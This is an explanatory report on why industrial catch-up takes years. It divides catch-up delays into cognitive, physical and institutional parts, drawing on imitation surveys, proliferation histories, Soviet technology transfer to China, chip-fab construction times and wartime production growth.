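# Why industrial catch-up takes years: understanding, building and organizing

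## What a catch-up delay is and how its parts are counted

Industrial catch-up is the process by which a country or firm comes to make something that others already make, such as steel, cars, memory chips or atomic bombs. Unlike the pioneer, the follower knows from the start that the product works, and it can often buy a licence, hire someone who has done the job, or take a finished example apart. Catching up still tends to take years. Researchers' estimates range from less than four years to forty-five, and much of that spread comes from differences in when they start and stop counting, not from how hard the products are to make.

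A *catch-up delay* is the time from a follower's decision to make an existing product to a stated milestone, such as the first working unit or volume production. Both the decision and the milestone need to be defined carefully.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The longest figures are counted from a technology's invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010) modelled the spread of 15 technologies through 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. A later working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covers 31 technologies and 139 countries and puts the average at 41 years. Neither figure is a catch-up delay in the sense above, because for much of that time nobody in the adopting country may have been trying to adopt the technology. For example, few people would have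 wanted a car before there were roads.

Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, measured a much narrower interval in *R&D and Innovation* (1984). He collected data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on what it took to imitate 48 new products legally. He counted from the start of the imitator's applied research, if it did any, until its version went on sale. Measured that way, imitation took about 70% as long as the original innovation. The same chapter reports that rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years of launch. Those four years can include a long period before the rival began work, so this figure mixes the difficulty of copying with the decision to copy.

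A government's catch-up is harder to date than a firm's. A state's leaders may hear of a new weapon, order a study of it some years later, and pay for a real programme later still. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts some 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. It also records where other scholars date the same steps differently. For the same country and the same bomb, a delay counted from exploration will be longer than one counted from launch. Americans who tried to predict the first Soviet bomb found that forecasters face the same problem. Countries that launched a programme and never finished it have no delay to measure. They are censored cases, and any average that leaves them out is biased.

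The choice of end date can change the measured delay just as much. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans 2010) compares two common end points, a state's first nuclear test and its possession of enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) for one bomb. In November 1993, American intelligence judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two weapons, based on the plutonium it had allegedly accumulated. North Korea first tested a device in 2006. The explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton, and yields under about six kilotons have usually raised doubts about the design. Measured by fissile material, North Korea had caught up by the early 1990s, but on Hymans's reading of the test it still had not done so in 2006.

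Other milestones can follow a successful test. Hymans noted that after its tests of May 1998, India still needed at least a year of work before it could credibly claim a force it could use in an emergency. Commercial products also pass through several milestones, from the prototype to the first sale to output at the planned volume, and a firm can reach one years before the next.

Parity with the leader is the hardest end date to fix, because the leader keeps improving. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) cites the economist Barry Naughton's judgement that China's industrial technology was a century behind that of developed countries in 1949 and comparable to it ten years later, thanks to Soviet machinery. This is parity in the best equipment installed, which does not mean that Chinese plants ran the equipment as well as its makers did or that they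 would still be level a decade later. The same paper has evidence that many plants did not keep their gains.

### The three parts

Once the clock has a start and a stop, the time between them divides into three parts according to what the project is waiting for:

- The *cognitive part* is time in which the project waits for someone to work out what to make and how.
- The *physical part* is time in which it waits for plants, equipment, materials or production runs.
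- The *institutional part* is time in which it waits for decisions, money, permits, staff or competent management.

How a stretch of time counts depends on what the project is waiting for, not on what people are doing meanwhile. If engineers spend a year working on drawings while the project waits for a furnace, that year counts as physical time.

The cognitive part of the delay is more than the time needed to read the blueprints, because much of what a follower lacks is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people have from practice and that nobody has written down, or that nobody can. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes the idea from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi and gives an example from Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Iranians had the materials and plenty of information about how to build the machines, yet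 a significant number went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to wreck a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. By then they had lost a number of centrifuges and, by Carrigan's estimate, probably weeks of work.

The missing knowledge in that case was an instruction to wear fabric gloves, which is easy to write down. It was tacit only in the weak sense that it had not reached the people who needed it. Other know-how is hard to put in writing at all, and people learn it by working beside someone who has it, which is why so many nuclear programmes sent their scientists to foreign laboratories. The difference matters for what a very well-read machine could do. It might quickly guess that fabric gloves were needed, or at least rank contamination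 among the likeliest causes, but it would have more trouble with a skill that no text describes.

Dividing the delay into parts is useful because abundant machine intelligence acts first on the cognitive part. It can search the literature, compare designs and propose a process long before construction starts. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI systems will become and very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. AI could also shorten the other two parts. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes an earlier phase in which AI directs human workers. How much time either would save depends on how long those two parts take to begin with.

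### Why the parts cannot simply be added

Stages of a project overlap. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied how far firms ran the stages of an innovation in parallel and how the overlap related to the innovation's costs. When stages overlap, the years spent on each add up to more than the calendar years the project takes, so adding up the time people spent on one part does not give that part's share of the delay.

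*Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines a project's *critical path* as the path of longest duration through its sequence of dependent activities, which determines the earliest date the project can finish. Activities off that path have *float*, the time they can slip without delaying the end of the project.

In the parallel example, an invented project, a firm needs three years to work out a design and five years to build the plant. It can start both on the same day because it knows roughly what kind of building and power supply it will need. When both are ready, the plant needs a one-year *ramp*, the period between its first output and its planned volume and quality. The project therefore takes six years, five for the plant and one for the ramp. Design has two years of *float*, meaning it could take up to two years longer without delaying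 the project.

| Change to the parallel example | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 6 years |
| Instant design | 6 years |
| Instant plant | 4 years |
| Instant design and instant plant | 1 year |

Instant design saves no time, since the firm still has to wait for the plant. An instant plant removes five years of construction but saves only two, because the three-year design then becomes the longest path. GAO's *Best Practice 6* warns managers that activities on a nearly critical path are likely to overtake the existing critical path. The bottom row shows that the two changes together save five years, though separately they save none and two. So in a project like this one, how much of the delay is cognitive depends on what else has already become faster.

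Stages that run strictly one after another are simpler. Let *t* be the time a stage takes now and *s* the factor by which it gets faster, with *s* = 1 for a stage that does not change. Then:

**new total = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ**

This formula is closely related to Amdahl's law in computer engineering. Built In's *What Is Amdahl's Law?* gives the example of a program that spends a quarter of its running time loading data. However fast the rest becomes, the program can never run more than four times faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

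A second invented project, the eight-year example, has four stages in sequence: two years each for understanding the design, construction, the ramp and institutional waits. The equal split keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate. Doubling the speed of understanding cuts the total to 7 years, a tenfold speed-up cuts it to 6.2, and a hundredfold speed-up cuts it to 2/100 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.02. Any speed-up beyond tenfold therefore saves at most about ten more weeks. Doubling the speed of all four stages would save more, bringing the total to 4 years.

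### Two complications

The formula assumes that each stage belongs to one part, but the ramp combines cognitive and physical work. A new plant usually makes too many defective units, and engineers reduce the number by finding a likely cause, changing the process, running it again and measuring the output. Working out what to change is cognitive work, while running the line is physical. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity would not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the team, because they would have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell adds that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the line would let them run many tests at once.

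Better thinking can therefore shorten a ramp by reducing both the pauses between rounds and the number of rounds. If half of the ramp in the eight-year example is spent waiting for someone to work out the next change, and that half also becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 6.02 years to 5.03. This result depends on the assumed share of one half, and only evidence from real plants could supply the actual share.

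Institutions cause a different problem because they add delays of their own and also change the speed of everything else. Clark (1987), writing with the car industry in mind, traced the time and cost of developing a product to a firm's organizational capabilities, meaning its engineering know-how, procedures and information systems. These capabilities last a long time. He observed that a car design lasts for years and that the organization that develops it may last for decades.

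A badly run project can thus be slow even with every permit in hand. If competent managers would have built the plant in the eight-year example in 18 months and finished the ramp in another 18, poor organization costs the project three years. Only two of those years appear as institutional waits; the third is counted as construction and ramp time. Counting only the visible waits therefore understates the institutional part of the delay and overstates the physical part. This error matters for both policy and forecasts, because quicker permits would recover none of the third year.

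### What evidence can separate the parts

Stage-by-stage surveys are the most direct source. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, compared 50 matched pairs of Japanese and American firms and divided the cost of bringing a new product to market among six stages. Tooling, equipment and manufacturing facilities accounted for 44% of the total in Japan and 23% in the United States, and applied research for 14% in Japan and 18% in the United States. These shares of cost can't be converted into shares of time, because a press that takes up a third of the budget can arrive in a month.

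Mansfield asked a smaller sample of 30 pairs of firms how long they took with products based on outside technology and with products based on their own. American firms that started from outside technology saved time in development, which ends when the product exists. They saved none in commercialization, which runs from then to the first sale, and overall they took almost as long as with their own inventions. Japanese firms took about 25% less time with outside technology. So access to existing knowledge shortened development, the stage closest to the cognitive part, in both countries, and how much of that saving remained at launch depended on what the firm did next. The figures are firms' own averages over ten years of products, so they are precise enough to show a pattern of this size but too coarse to show finer ones.

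Dated milestones come from construction records, company archives and government files. They are harder to misremember than averages, but they don't explain the intervals between them. In the 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union helped China build steel plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, each meant to duplicate the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. According to Giorcelli and Li, the furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, and a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan soon afterwards. The Soviet instructors arrived only in 1958, because the model was new even to them and they had needed time to learn to run it, and because their translators had been slow to learn Chinese. Archival records are needed to establish that part of this gap between machines and teachers was cognitive and part was a shortage of qualified staff.

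The same history provides the third kind of evidence, a comparison of projects that differ in one part. The instructors trained workers at Baotou, but the Soviet Union recalled its experts in 1960, before they could go on to Tangshan. A visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. Tangshan had the modern equipment but not the training, and its workers were copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping an enormous amount of output. Taiyuan was still running on the old domestic equipment its managers had installed as a stopgap.

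Giorcelli and Li followed 304 plants. By the time of the break, 98 had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. What each plant received depended mostly on fires, late deliveries and diplomacy, and the groups had looked alike beforehand, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. Plants with only machines outperformed plants with neither for about six years. Then the lead shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also had training outperformed the machines-only group by around 20% in output and productivity within 20 years, and by roughly 50% after 40.

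The study has two limits as a way of dividing a delay into parts. First, it measures how much the plants produced and how productively, but not how long each took to reach a given level, so it does not directly show a delay in years. Second, the plants received two kinds of training together. Engineers studied mathematics, physics and chemistry, which bear on the cognitive part of a delay, while supervisors learned operational planning, quality control and the management of workers, which bear on the institutional part. The comparison therefore separates the effect of machines from that of know-how, but not the effect of understanding from that of management.

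## Time spent understanding the design

The Chinese steel plants show that know-how can matter for decades, but not how long a follower needs to acquire it. Economists have mostly studied this by asking firms how long it takes to copy a rival's new product. For most products, the answer is between six months and three years. That includes time for equipment and the start of production as well as for understanding the design. Almost all the answers come from firms that already knew the business.

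### What a follower has to work out

A follower has to find out what the product is, what materials it needs, how far its parts may depart from their intended sizes (their tolerances), how to make the product, and why that method works.

Suppose a firm buys a gearbox to copy. It can take the gearbox apart to see how the parts fit together, and a laboratory can measure a shaft and identify the alloy. But the firm can't tell from one shaft whether a slightly thicker one would run just as well or seize. Measuring twenty gearboxes would show how much the maker's shafts vary, but not how much they could vary before the gearbox failed. The manufacturing process is harder to work out, because a finished shaft carries only traces of how its maker heated, cooled and ground it. And a firm that knows the steps but not the reasons for them won't know which one to adjust if the local steel contains a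 little more sulphur than the maker's.

Published, licensed or stolen documents fill some of these gaps. An 1851 American manual for cotton mill managers described the dimensions of the building, the gearing that carried power through it and the upkeep of each machine. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses it as an example of how much a nineteenth-century entrepreneur could learn by reading. But a manual contains only what its writer knew to be important and thought worth mentioning. Iran's centrifuge builders had plenty of written information, yet they learned that handling rotors with bare hands was a problem only after rotors broke.

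In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked American research executives to rate seven ways of learning about a rival's technology, from 1 for "not at all effective" to 7 for "very effective". A firm's own independent research scored highest, with 5.00 for new products and 4.76 for new processes. Taking the product apart scored 4.83 for products but only 4.07 for processes, by far the largest gap of the seven methods. Hiring the rival's research staff and reading publications each scored about 4 for both products and processes.

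So the executives thought a sample revealed more about the product than about how to make it, and that the best way to learn what a rival had done was largely to repeat the work. These ratings are opinions on a scale without natural units, so the difference between 4.8 and 5.0 means little. But the drop for processes is large enough to take seriously, and the gearbox example would lead us to expect it.

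How much a firm can learn from a sample also depends on the product. A chemist can often determine the composition of a new drug quickly and cheaply, and Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, says this is why drug companies depend so heavily on patents. Levin and colleagues found that guided missiles, welding apparatus and some other industrial machinery were very expensive to duplicate even where patents gave little protection. They attributed this to the products' complexity, which makes reverse engineering costly.

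A written description of a product sometimes helps an imitator more than a sample does. For two of the unpatented products in Mansfield's survey, the firms said that a patent would have made copying *quicker*, because it would have disclosed some of the essential information that the innovator had kept secret.

### How long competent firms take

A 1981 survey of 48 products by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitation took about 70% as long as the original innovation on average, but the times varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more than 100%, so a fair number took longer to copy than to invent.

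Imitation also cost about 65% as much as innovation on average, and for one product in seven it cost at least as much. Mansfield says that the copy in those cases was no better than the original. Often the innovator had an unpatented technological edge that came from long experience with related products and processes. This edge was tacit knowledge, and the cost of imitation suggests that the follower was paying to acquire experience as well as to work out one design.

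Some of the figures are estimates. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, but nobody had yet copied the other 14, so the innovating firms estimated what a copy would take. An innovator may well overestimate how hard its own work is to copy, but leaving those products out would have biased the sample towards products that were easy to copy.

Two later surveys covered many more industries and reported answers in months or years. Levin and colleagues had 650 respondents in 130 lines of business. Harabi, in *Innovation versus Imitation*, surveyed 358 firms in 127 Swiss industries in 1988. Both surveys separated major innovations from typical ones and patented innovations from unpatented ones. In the table, the Swiss figures are medians for products and processes together. The American figures cover only products and show how many industries gave each median answer.

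| Innovation to duplicate | Harabi: median time | Levin and colleagues: up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | about 2 years | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | about 16 months | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | about 18 months | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | about 10 months | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |

The figures for the two countries are similar. In the Swiss figures, patented innovations take about eight months longer to copy than unpatented ones, for both major and typical innovations. Some of that time is spent inventing a way around the patent, which is cognitive work but is needed only because of the law. A government that ignores foreign patents can skip this work, so the unpatented rows are a better measure of how hard the innovations are to copy.

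American executives also rated processes as slightly slower to duplicate than products in most categories. The gap is small, considering that a sample of a product reveals much less about the process used to make it than about the product itself. This may be because a firm can't duplicate a product without finding a way to make it, so the time to duplicate a product already includes much of the time to duplicate a process.

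### How much of that time goes on understanding

None of these figures isolates the time spent understanding the design. Mansfield measured the time up to the first sale, which could also include writing a specification, building a prototype or pilot plant, investing in equipment, and starting up manufacturing and marketing. Levin and colleagues used an even later end point, asking how long a rival would need to have "a significant impact on the market".

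The surveys at least give an upper limit on how long understanding a design takes. If a competent Swiss firm could duplicate a typical unpatented innovation in ten months, understanding it took less than that. For a major patented innovation, the limit is about two years. These figures are medians, so half of the answers were longer, but few American industries reported more than three years even for a major unpatented product.

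Getting below the ceiling is difficult, and the 70% ratio is less help than it looks. Assume that the stages run one after another and that a copier builds and starts up its plant no faster than the innovator did. Let *c* be the share of the innovator's time that went on understanding, and *f* the fraction of that work the copier has to repeat. Then:

**imitation time ÷ innovation time = (1 − c) + f × c = 0.70**

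It follows that *c* × (1 − *f*) = 0.30, which many pairs of values satisfy. Suppose a hypothetical product took ten years to develop and seven to copy. If the innovator spent three years on understanding, the copier spent none, and all seven of its years went to physical or institutional work. If the innovator spent six years on understanding, the copier spent three, and if the innovator spent nine, the copier spent six. The ratio measures how much time a follower saves because somebody else has already solved the problem, but not how much of the follower's remaining time is cognitive.

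In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally had detailed information about the nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Levin and colleagues compared this with their own finding that rivals usually took one to three years to duplicate a major innovation or a typical patented one. If both periods began at the same time, a rival would know how the product worked after six to twelve months and would then need from zero to two and a half more years to produce an effective copy.

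This subtraction is rough. It may overstate the time needed for understanding, because firms may not have tried very hard to find out how the product worked during the first months. It also misses some of the time needed, because knowing how a product works is less than knowing how to make it. Still, it is the closest the survey evidence comes to timing understanding separately, and it suggests months rather than years for firms already in the industry.

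A third approach is to break down innovation cost by stage, as Mansfield did in comparing Japanese and American firms. The heavy Japanese spending on tooling and equipment, mentioned earlier, comes from this breakdown. The full breakdown for products introduced in 1985 is as follows.

| Stage | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 14% | 18% |
| Product specification | 7% | 8% |
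| Prototype or pilot plant | 16% | 17% |
| Tooling, equipment and facilities | 44% | 23% |
| Manufacturing start-up | 10% | 17% |
| Marketing start-up | 8% | 17% |

Research and specification, where firms mostly work out what to make, account for 21% of the cost in Japan and 26% in the United States. Adding prototypes and pilot plants, where firms learn what they can only find out through trials, brings the totals to 37% and 43%. The shares of time can be very different from these shares of cost. A firm might spend $2 million on a design that takes ten engineers two years, then buy $8 million of machinery that arrives in six months. Design would then account for 20% of the cost but 80% of the time.

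A stage's share of the budget is a poor guide to how long it takes, not only because machines are expensive and engineers are cheap, but also because firms can pay to finish sooner. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, examined 20 projects that set up plants abroad using American technology and found that finishing sooner cost more. A stage may therefore take a large share of the budget because the firm paid to shorten it. Saving time cost more when nobody had yet used the technology commercially, which suggests that a follower working with proven technology can speed up more cheaply than a pioneer.

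Mansfield's data on time are more limited but more relevant. Firms in both countries agreed that the Japanese brought new products and processes to market faster on average. American firms put the difference at 6% and Japanese firms at 18%. In the smaller sample of 30 matched pairs, Mansfield found that the Japanese were faster only with products based on outside technology. Firms in the two countries took about equally long with their own inventions.

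Much of the difference arose after development. Japanese firms commercialized outside technology about 10% faster than their own, while American firms took longer to commercialize outside technology than their own. Mansfield observed that the Japanese were more inclined to make technical changes to the imitated product and cut its production cost, while the Americans spent heavily on positioning it in the market. He used this to explain the difference in cost, but did not test whether it also explains the difference in time.

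Together with the earlier survey, this gives a rough estimate of how much time followers save. Having someone else's solution saved about 30% of the time across the 48 products, about 25% in the Japanese firms and very little in the American ones. The savings should have been larger if knowing that a product works and being able to study it removed most of the work. Either followers still had to work out much of the design for themselves, or understanding it never took most of the time. The evidence on leaks favours the second explanation, at least for established firms.

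### When the owner is willing to teach

Most imitators have to guess at what the innovator knows, but a subsidiary or licensee can ask. If understanding a design took time only because information was hard to get, that time should disappear when the technology's owner is willing to share everything.

It doesn't disappear entirely. In another 1977 paper, *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece treated transfer as a cost in its own right, defined as the value of all the resources a company has to use to transfer a manufacturing technology successfully from plants in one country to plants in another. The definition rests on the observation that drawings alone do not make a working plant, and that people have to spend effort passing on and absorbing the knowledge that goes with them. Like the stage split, though, it measures resources rather than time, so a transfer can use many engineers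 and still be quick.

Mansfield's work with Anthony Romeo on American multinationals provides something closer to a measure of time. About 27% of the technologies that these companies transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978. A technology's age at transfer includes all the years before anyone decided to share it, and industrial technology seems unlikely to have become so much easier to explain within a decade. More probably, the parent companies became more willing to send new technology abroad or had more subsidiaries ready to receive it. If so, much of the earlier delay was institutional, though from outside it might look like time the subsidiaries needed to learn.

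### Whether the surveys understate a novice's delay

All of these figures come from firms that were already good at this, so they may not apply to newcomers. A chemical company copying another company's plastic already has laboratories, suppliers and people who have made similar plastics for years, while a country building its first chemical plant has none of these.

The surveys support the objection. Levin and colleagues left out firms without publicly traded shares, and acknowledged that their sample therefore had too few start-ups. They also asked how many firms would be able to duplicate an innovation. The usual answer was three to five for a major innovation and six to ten for a typical one. Harabi got a median of three for major innovations, five for typical processes and six for typical products. In most cases the Swiss firms were considering the whole international market. The durations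 in the table are therefore the times that a handful of the best-placed rivals would need. Firms that could not duplicate an innovation have no duration to report, much like the countries that started a bomb programme and never finished.

Experience in the field appears to separate the capable firms from the rest. Mansfield notes that countries which spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products sooner, even when the invention came from elsewhere. Such research helps partly by keeping people on hand who can understand what others have done. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal call the ability to use technology developed by others *absorptive capacity*. A novice has to build this capacity before the period measured in the surveys would begin.

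The surveys cover new products, whose makers were still guarding what they knew. A country catching up usually has an easier start because it begins with an older product, for which there are textbooks, retired engineers for hire and companies that sell the machines. The survey figures may therefore be too short for a novice attempting a new product but roughly right for one attempting an old product with plenty of help. The surveys don't show which case is more common.

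Japan in the late nineteenth century is an unusually well-documented example of a country new to industry. Primary products such as raw materials still made up 80% of its exports in 1883, 25 years after it opened to trade and 15 years after the Meiji Restoration brought in a reforming government. Over the next 13 years the share of manufactures tripled to around 60%, where it stayed until the Second World War.

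Juhász and colleagues link this sudden change to technical books. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870 English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84% of all technical books. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese readers were hardly better off, and translation was difficult because Japanese had no words for much of the new technology. The government produced a large dictionary of technical terms and paid for translations; 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890 only English and French had a larger technical literature than Japanese.

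Much else was changing in Japan, so timing alone would prove little. The researchers therefore looked at which industries grew. To estimate how much each industry stood to gain from the new technology, they measured how closely the wording of its English technical manuals resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textiles scored high and charcoal scored low. In Japan, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher increased its exports about 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared only after the technical books did. On average, regions without such books did not show the pattern, while regions that spoke one of the four leading technical languages showed a weaker form of it.

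This is good evidence that written knowledge mattered. Juhász and colleagues go further and interpret it as support for the view that such knowledge was necessary, though not sufficient, for industrialization. One country's sudden change is limited evidence for so strong a claim. Industries with the most to learn from British patents also had the most to gain from imported machines and foreign instructors, and if those arrived in the same years, the comparison would overstate the effect of the books. Banks and railways are less plausible alternative explanations, because other late developers built them too and did not see the same surge.

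Even if the books deserve most of the credit, much of the wait for them was institutional by the definitions used here. British mill owners had understood cotton spinning for decades, but Japanese entrepreneurs lacked a dictionary and a body of translations. No private publisher had been able to supply these, and they came when the state decided to pay for them. The whole wait should therefore not be counted as the time a novice needs to understand a cotton mill.

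Juhász and colleagues cite figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Japan had no modern textile and weaving mills in 1870. By 1910 its output per unit of capital in the two industries was 96% and 98% of Britain's, compared with 79% and 66% for China. Japan therefore took at most forty years to come close to British performance in these industries, and may have done so well before 1910. The figures don't show how much of that time was spent learning how the machines worked.

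## Time spent building plants and obtaining equipment

Once a follower knows what to make, it has to build a plant. Construction times are among the best documented for chip plants, known as fabs, because firms have built hundreds of them and an industry database has logged the dates. The average fab took almost two years from the start of construction to first production. Car factories can be built in less than a year. But if a plant needs a machine that nobody will sell, the wait can last a decade or more.

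### From site to first production

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, divides fab construction into three phases. Builders first erect and enclose the structure. They then fit it out with mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems. Finally, they install the production machines, which the industry calls tools, and connect them to the utilities. The site also needs a utility plant, electrical substations and wastewater treatment.

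Most of this order is unavoidable. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, crews start with piles, foundations and underground services, then build the concrete, steel frame and shell. Crews can't keep a cleanroom clean until the building keeps dust out, and a tool can't run without power, gases and drains. Finally, tools and rooms have to go through *qualification*, measurements showing that they perform as specified. Tool installation, cleanroom qualification, air balancing and electrical testing must happen in sequence, according to ABM's *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness*.

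A big modern fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work and can house 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, according to figures in Semiconductor Digest from Exyte, a builder that has worked on close to 300 fabs. At that size, workers have 100,000 connections to fit and check. If each worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, finishing in 20 months takes roughly 10,000 people.

Design and ordering are easier to overlap with other work. Engineers can release foundation drawings while still designing the floors above. Many fab materials have had lead times of over a year, and Bechtel's *Accelerating semiconductor fab construction* warns that builders may have to order them before early engineering is complete. Austin Commercial (2026), another contractor, also says that finishing on time requires ordering cleanroom systems, electrical equipment and specialty tools early.

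How long a plant takes to complete can depend heavily on when the firm orders its equipment. In an invented example, the building and its utilities take 14 months, the slowest tools arrive 12 months after the firm orders them, and installation and qualification take six months. A firm that orders on the first day can finish in 20 months, while one that waits until the building is ready needs 32. However, ordering early means committing money before the design is settled. Faster construction alone would save the early-ordering firm at most two months, because the tools would still take a year to arrive.

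Builders often plan in reverse order. *Closing The Loop* (Wachsnicht, 2022) recommends starting with how the tools will be installed and working backward to the pipes and building those tools require.

### How long 635 chip plants took

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, collected dates for about 635 fabs built on new sites around the world between 1990 and 2020. The fabs took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production.

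| Region | Average days | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 22 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The regional averages are fairly close, considering how much wages, laws and climates differ. Plants in the Americas took five months longer to build on average than those in Japan, which matters a great deal to a chipmaker but is a modest difference for a project of this size.

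The changes over time are larger. In the United States the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. In China the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the number of projects rose from 75 to 95. Taiwan built about as many fabs in each decade and shows no clear trend, with averages of 610, 703 and 642 days. VerWey blames permits for part of the American slowdown. Lack of practice could be another cause, since American crews were building fewer than half as many fabs as before, but the averages aren't enough to separate the two effects.

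Very large fabs did not take much longer to build than ordinary ones. China built 32 that could start processing at least 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. They took 655 days on average, slightly less than Chinese fabs in general. In the four other regions that built fabs of this size, the averages ranged from 664 to 731 days, though each region had only a handful. Builders of a bigger plant can add crews and work on more of it at once, so construction time seems to depend more on the steps that must be done one after another than on the total amount of work.

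VerWey's figures leave out several things that would lengthen the delay:

- The clock starts with construction, so it misses the design of the plant, the choice of site and the permits needed to break ground.
- It stops at first production, before the firm has raised the yield and reached the planned output.
- The sample contains only fabs that were producing by December 2020, so abandoned and unfinished projects are missing.

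The last omission also affects the comparison between decades. A fab begun in January 2019 could enter the sample only if it was producing within 700 days. If VerWey sorted the fabs by starting date, the omission removed slow projects from the 2010s and made that decade look faster than it was. This may explain some of China's improvement, and the American slowdown may be worse than the figures show.

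The average is less useful as a measure of how fast anyone could build for two other reasons. Semiconductor Engineering notes that installing the tools accounts for about half the cost of a fab, so owners sometimes leave a finished shell empty during a slump. Any such pauses count towards the 682 days, although they result from the owner's decision to wait rather than from slow construction. VerWey also excluded expansions of existing fabs, which leading firms such as Samsung and TSMC often undertake and which may well be quicker.

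Even so, the figures suggest a rough minimum for the physical part of a chipmaker's catch-up delay. Many of these fabs belonged to firms that had made chips for years and could hire contractors that had built many fabs. These firms had little left to learn about what a fab was or how to run one, but they still needed almost two years. A newcomer using the same methods has no obvious reason to be faster. The best times are not far below the average. Exyte's example of Taiwanese efficiency is a very large fab that took about 20 months. A follower should therefore expect to spend at least a year and a half on construction, unless it can take over or extend an existing plant. This minimum applies to human builders using present methods, and much faster construction might be physically possible.

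A chip fab takes more than 20 months to build. Swiss executives thought rivals could duplicate a typical unpatented innovation in ten months, so most of those rivals must have already had a suitable plant or needed a much simpler one.

### Car factories, robots and wartime production

Most factories are easier to build than fabs. In their Epoch AI study *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how fast robot output could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. They used car plants as their main guide to construction time because assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid robot.

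Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière estimate that new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months, and that six to nine months is realistic when demand is huge and cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant is much quicker. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to make electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

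By these estimates, a Western car or robot factory takes longer than the average Japanese fab. A fab is far more complicated, so technical difficulty can't explain the difference. The Louisville conversion suggests that Western firms can equip a plant about as fast as Chinese firms once they have a site and a building, so they probably spend much of the extra time obtaining those. The comparison is loose because trial production at one car plant is a different milestone from first production at a fab.

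To study the effect of urgency, Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after sudden surges in demand. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means output doubles each year. The last column is the second factor divided by the first.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
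| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

By one estimate, a surge in demand multiplied the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Synthetic rubber is far above that range, but it is the case closest to a follower's position because the industry started from almost nothing, whereas car companies could convert existing factories to make military vehicles. Rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year, yet building the industry still took four years, even with massive government funding during a war. A high growth rate is easy to reach from a tiny base, so the four years are more informative for a newcomer.

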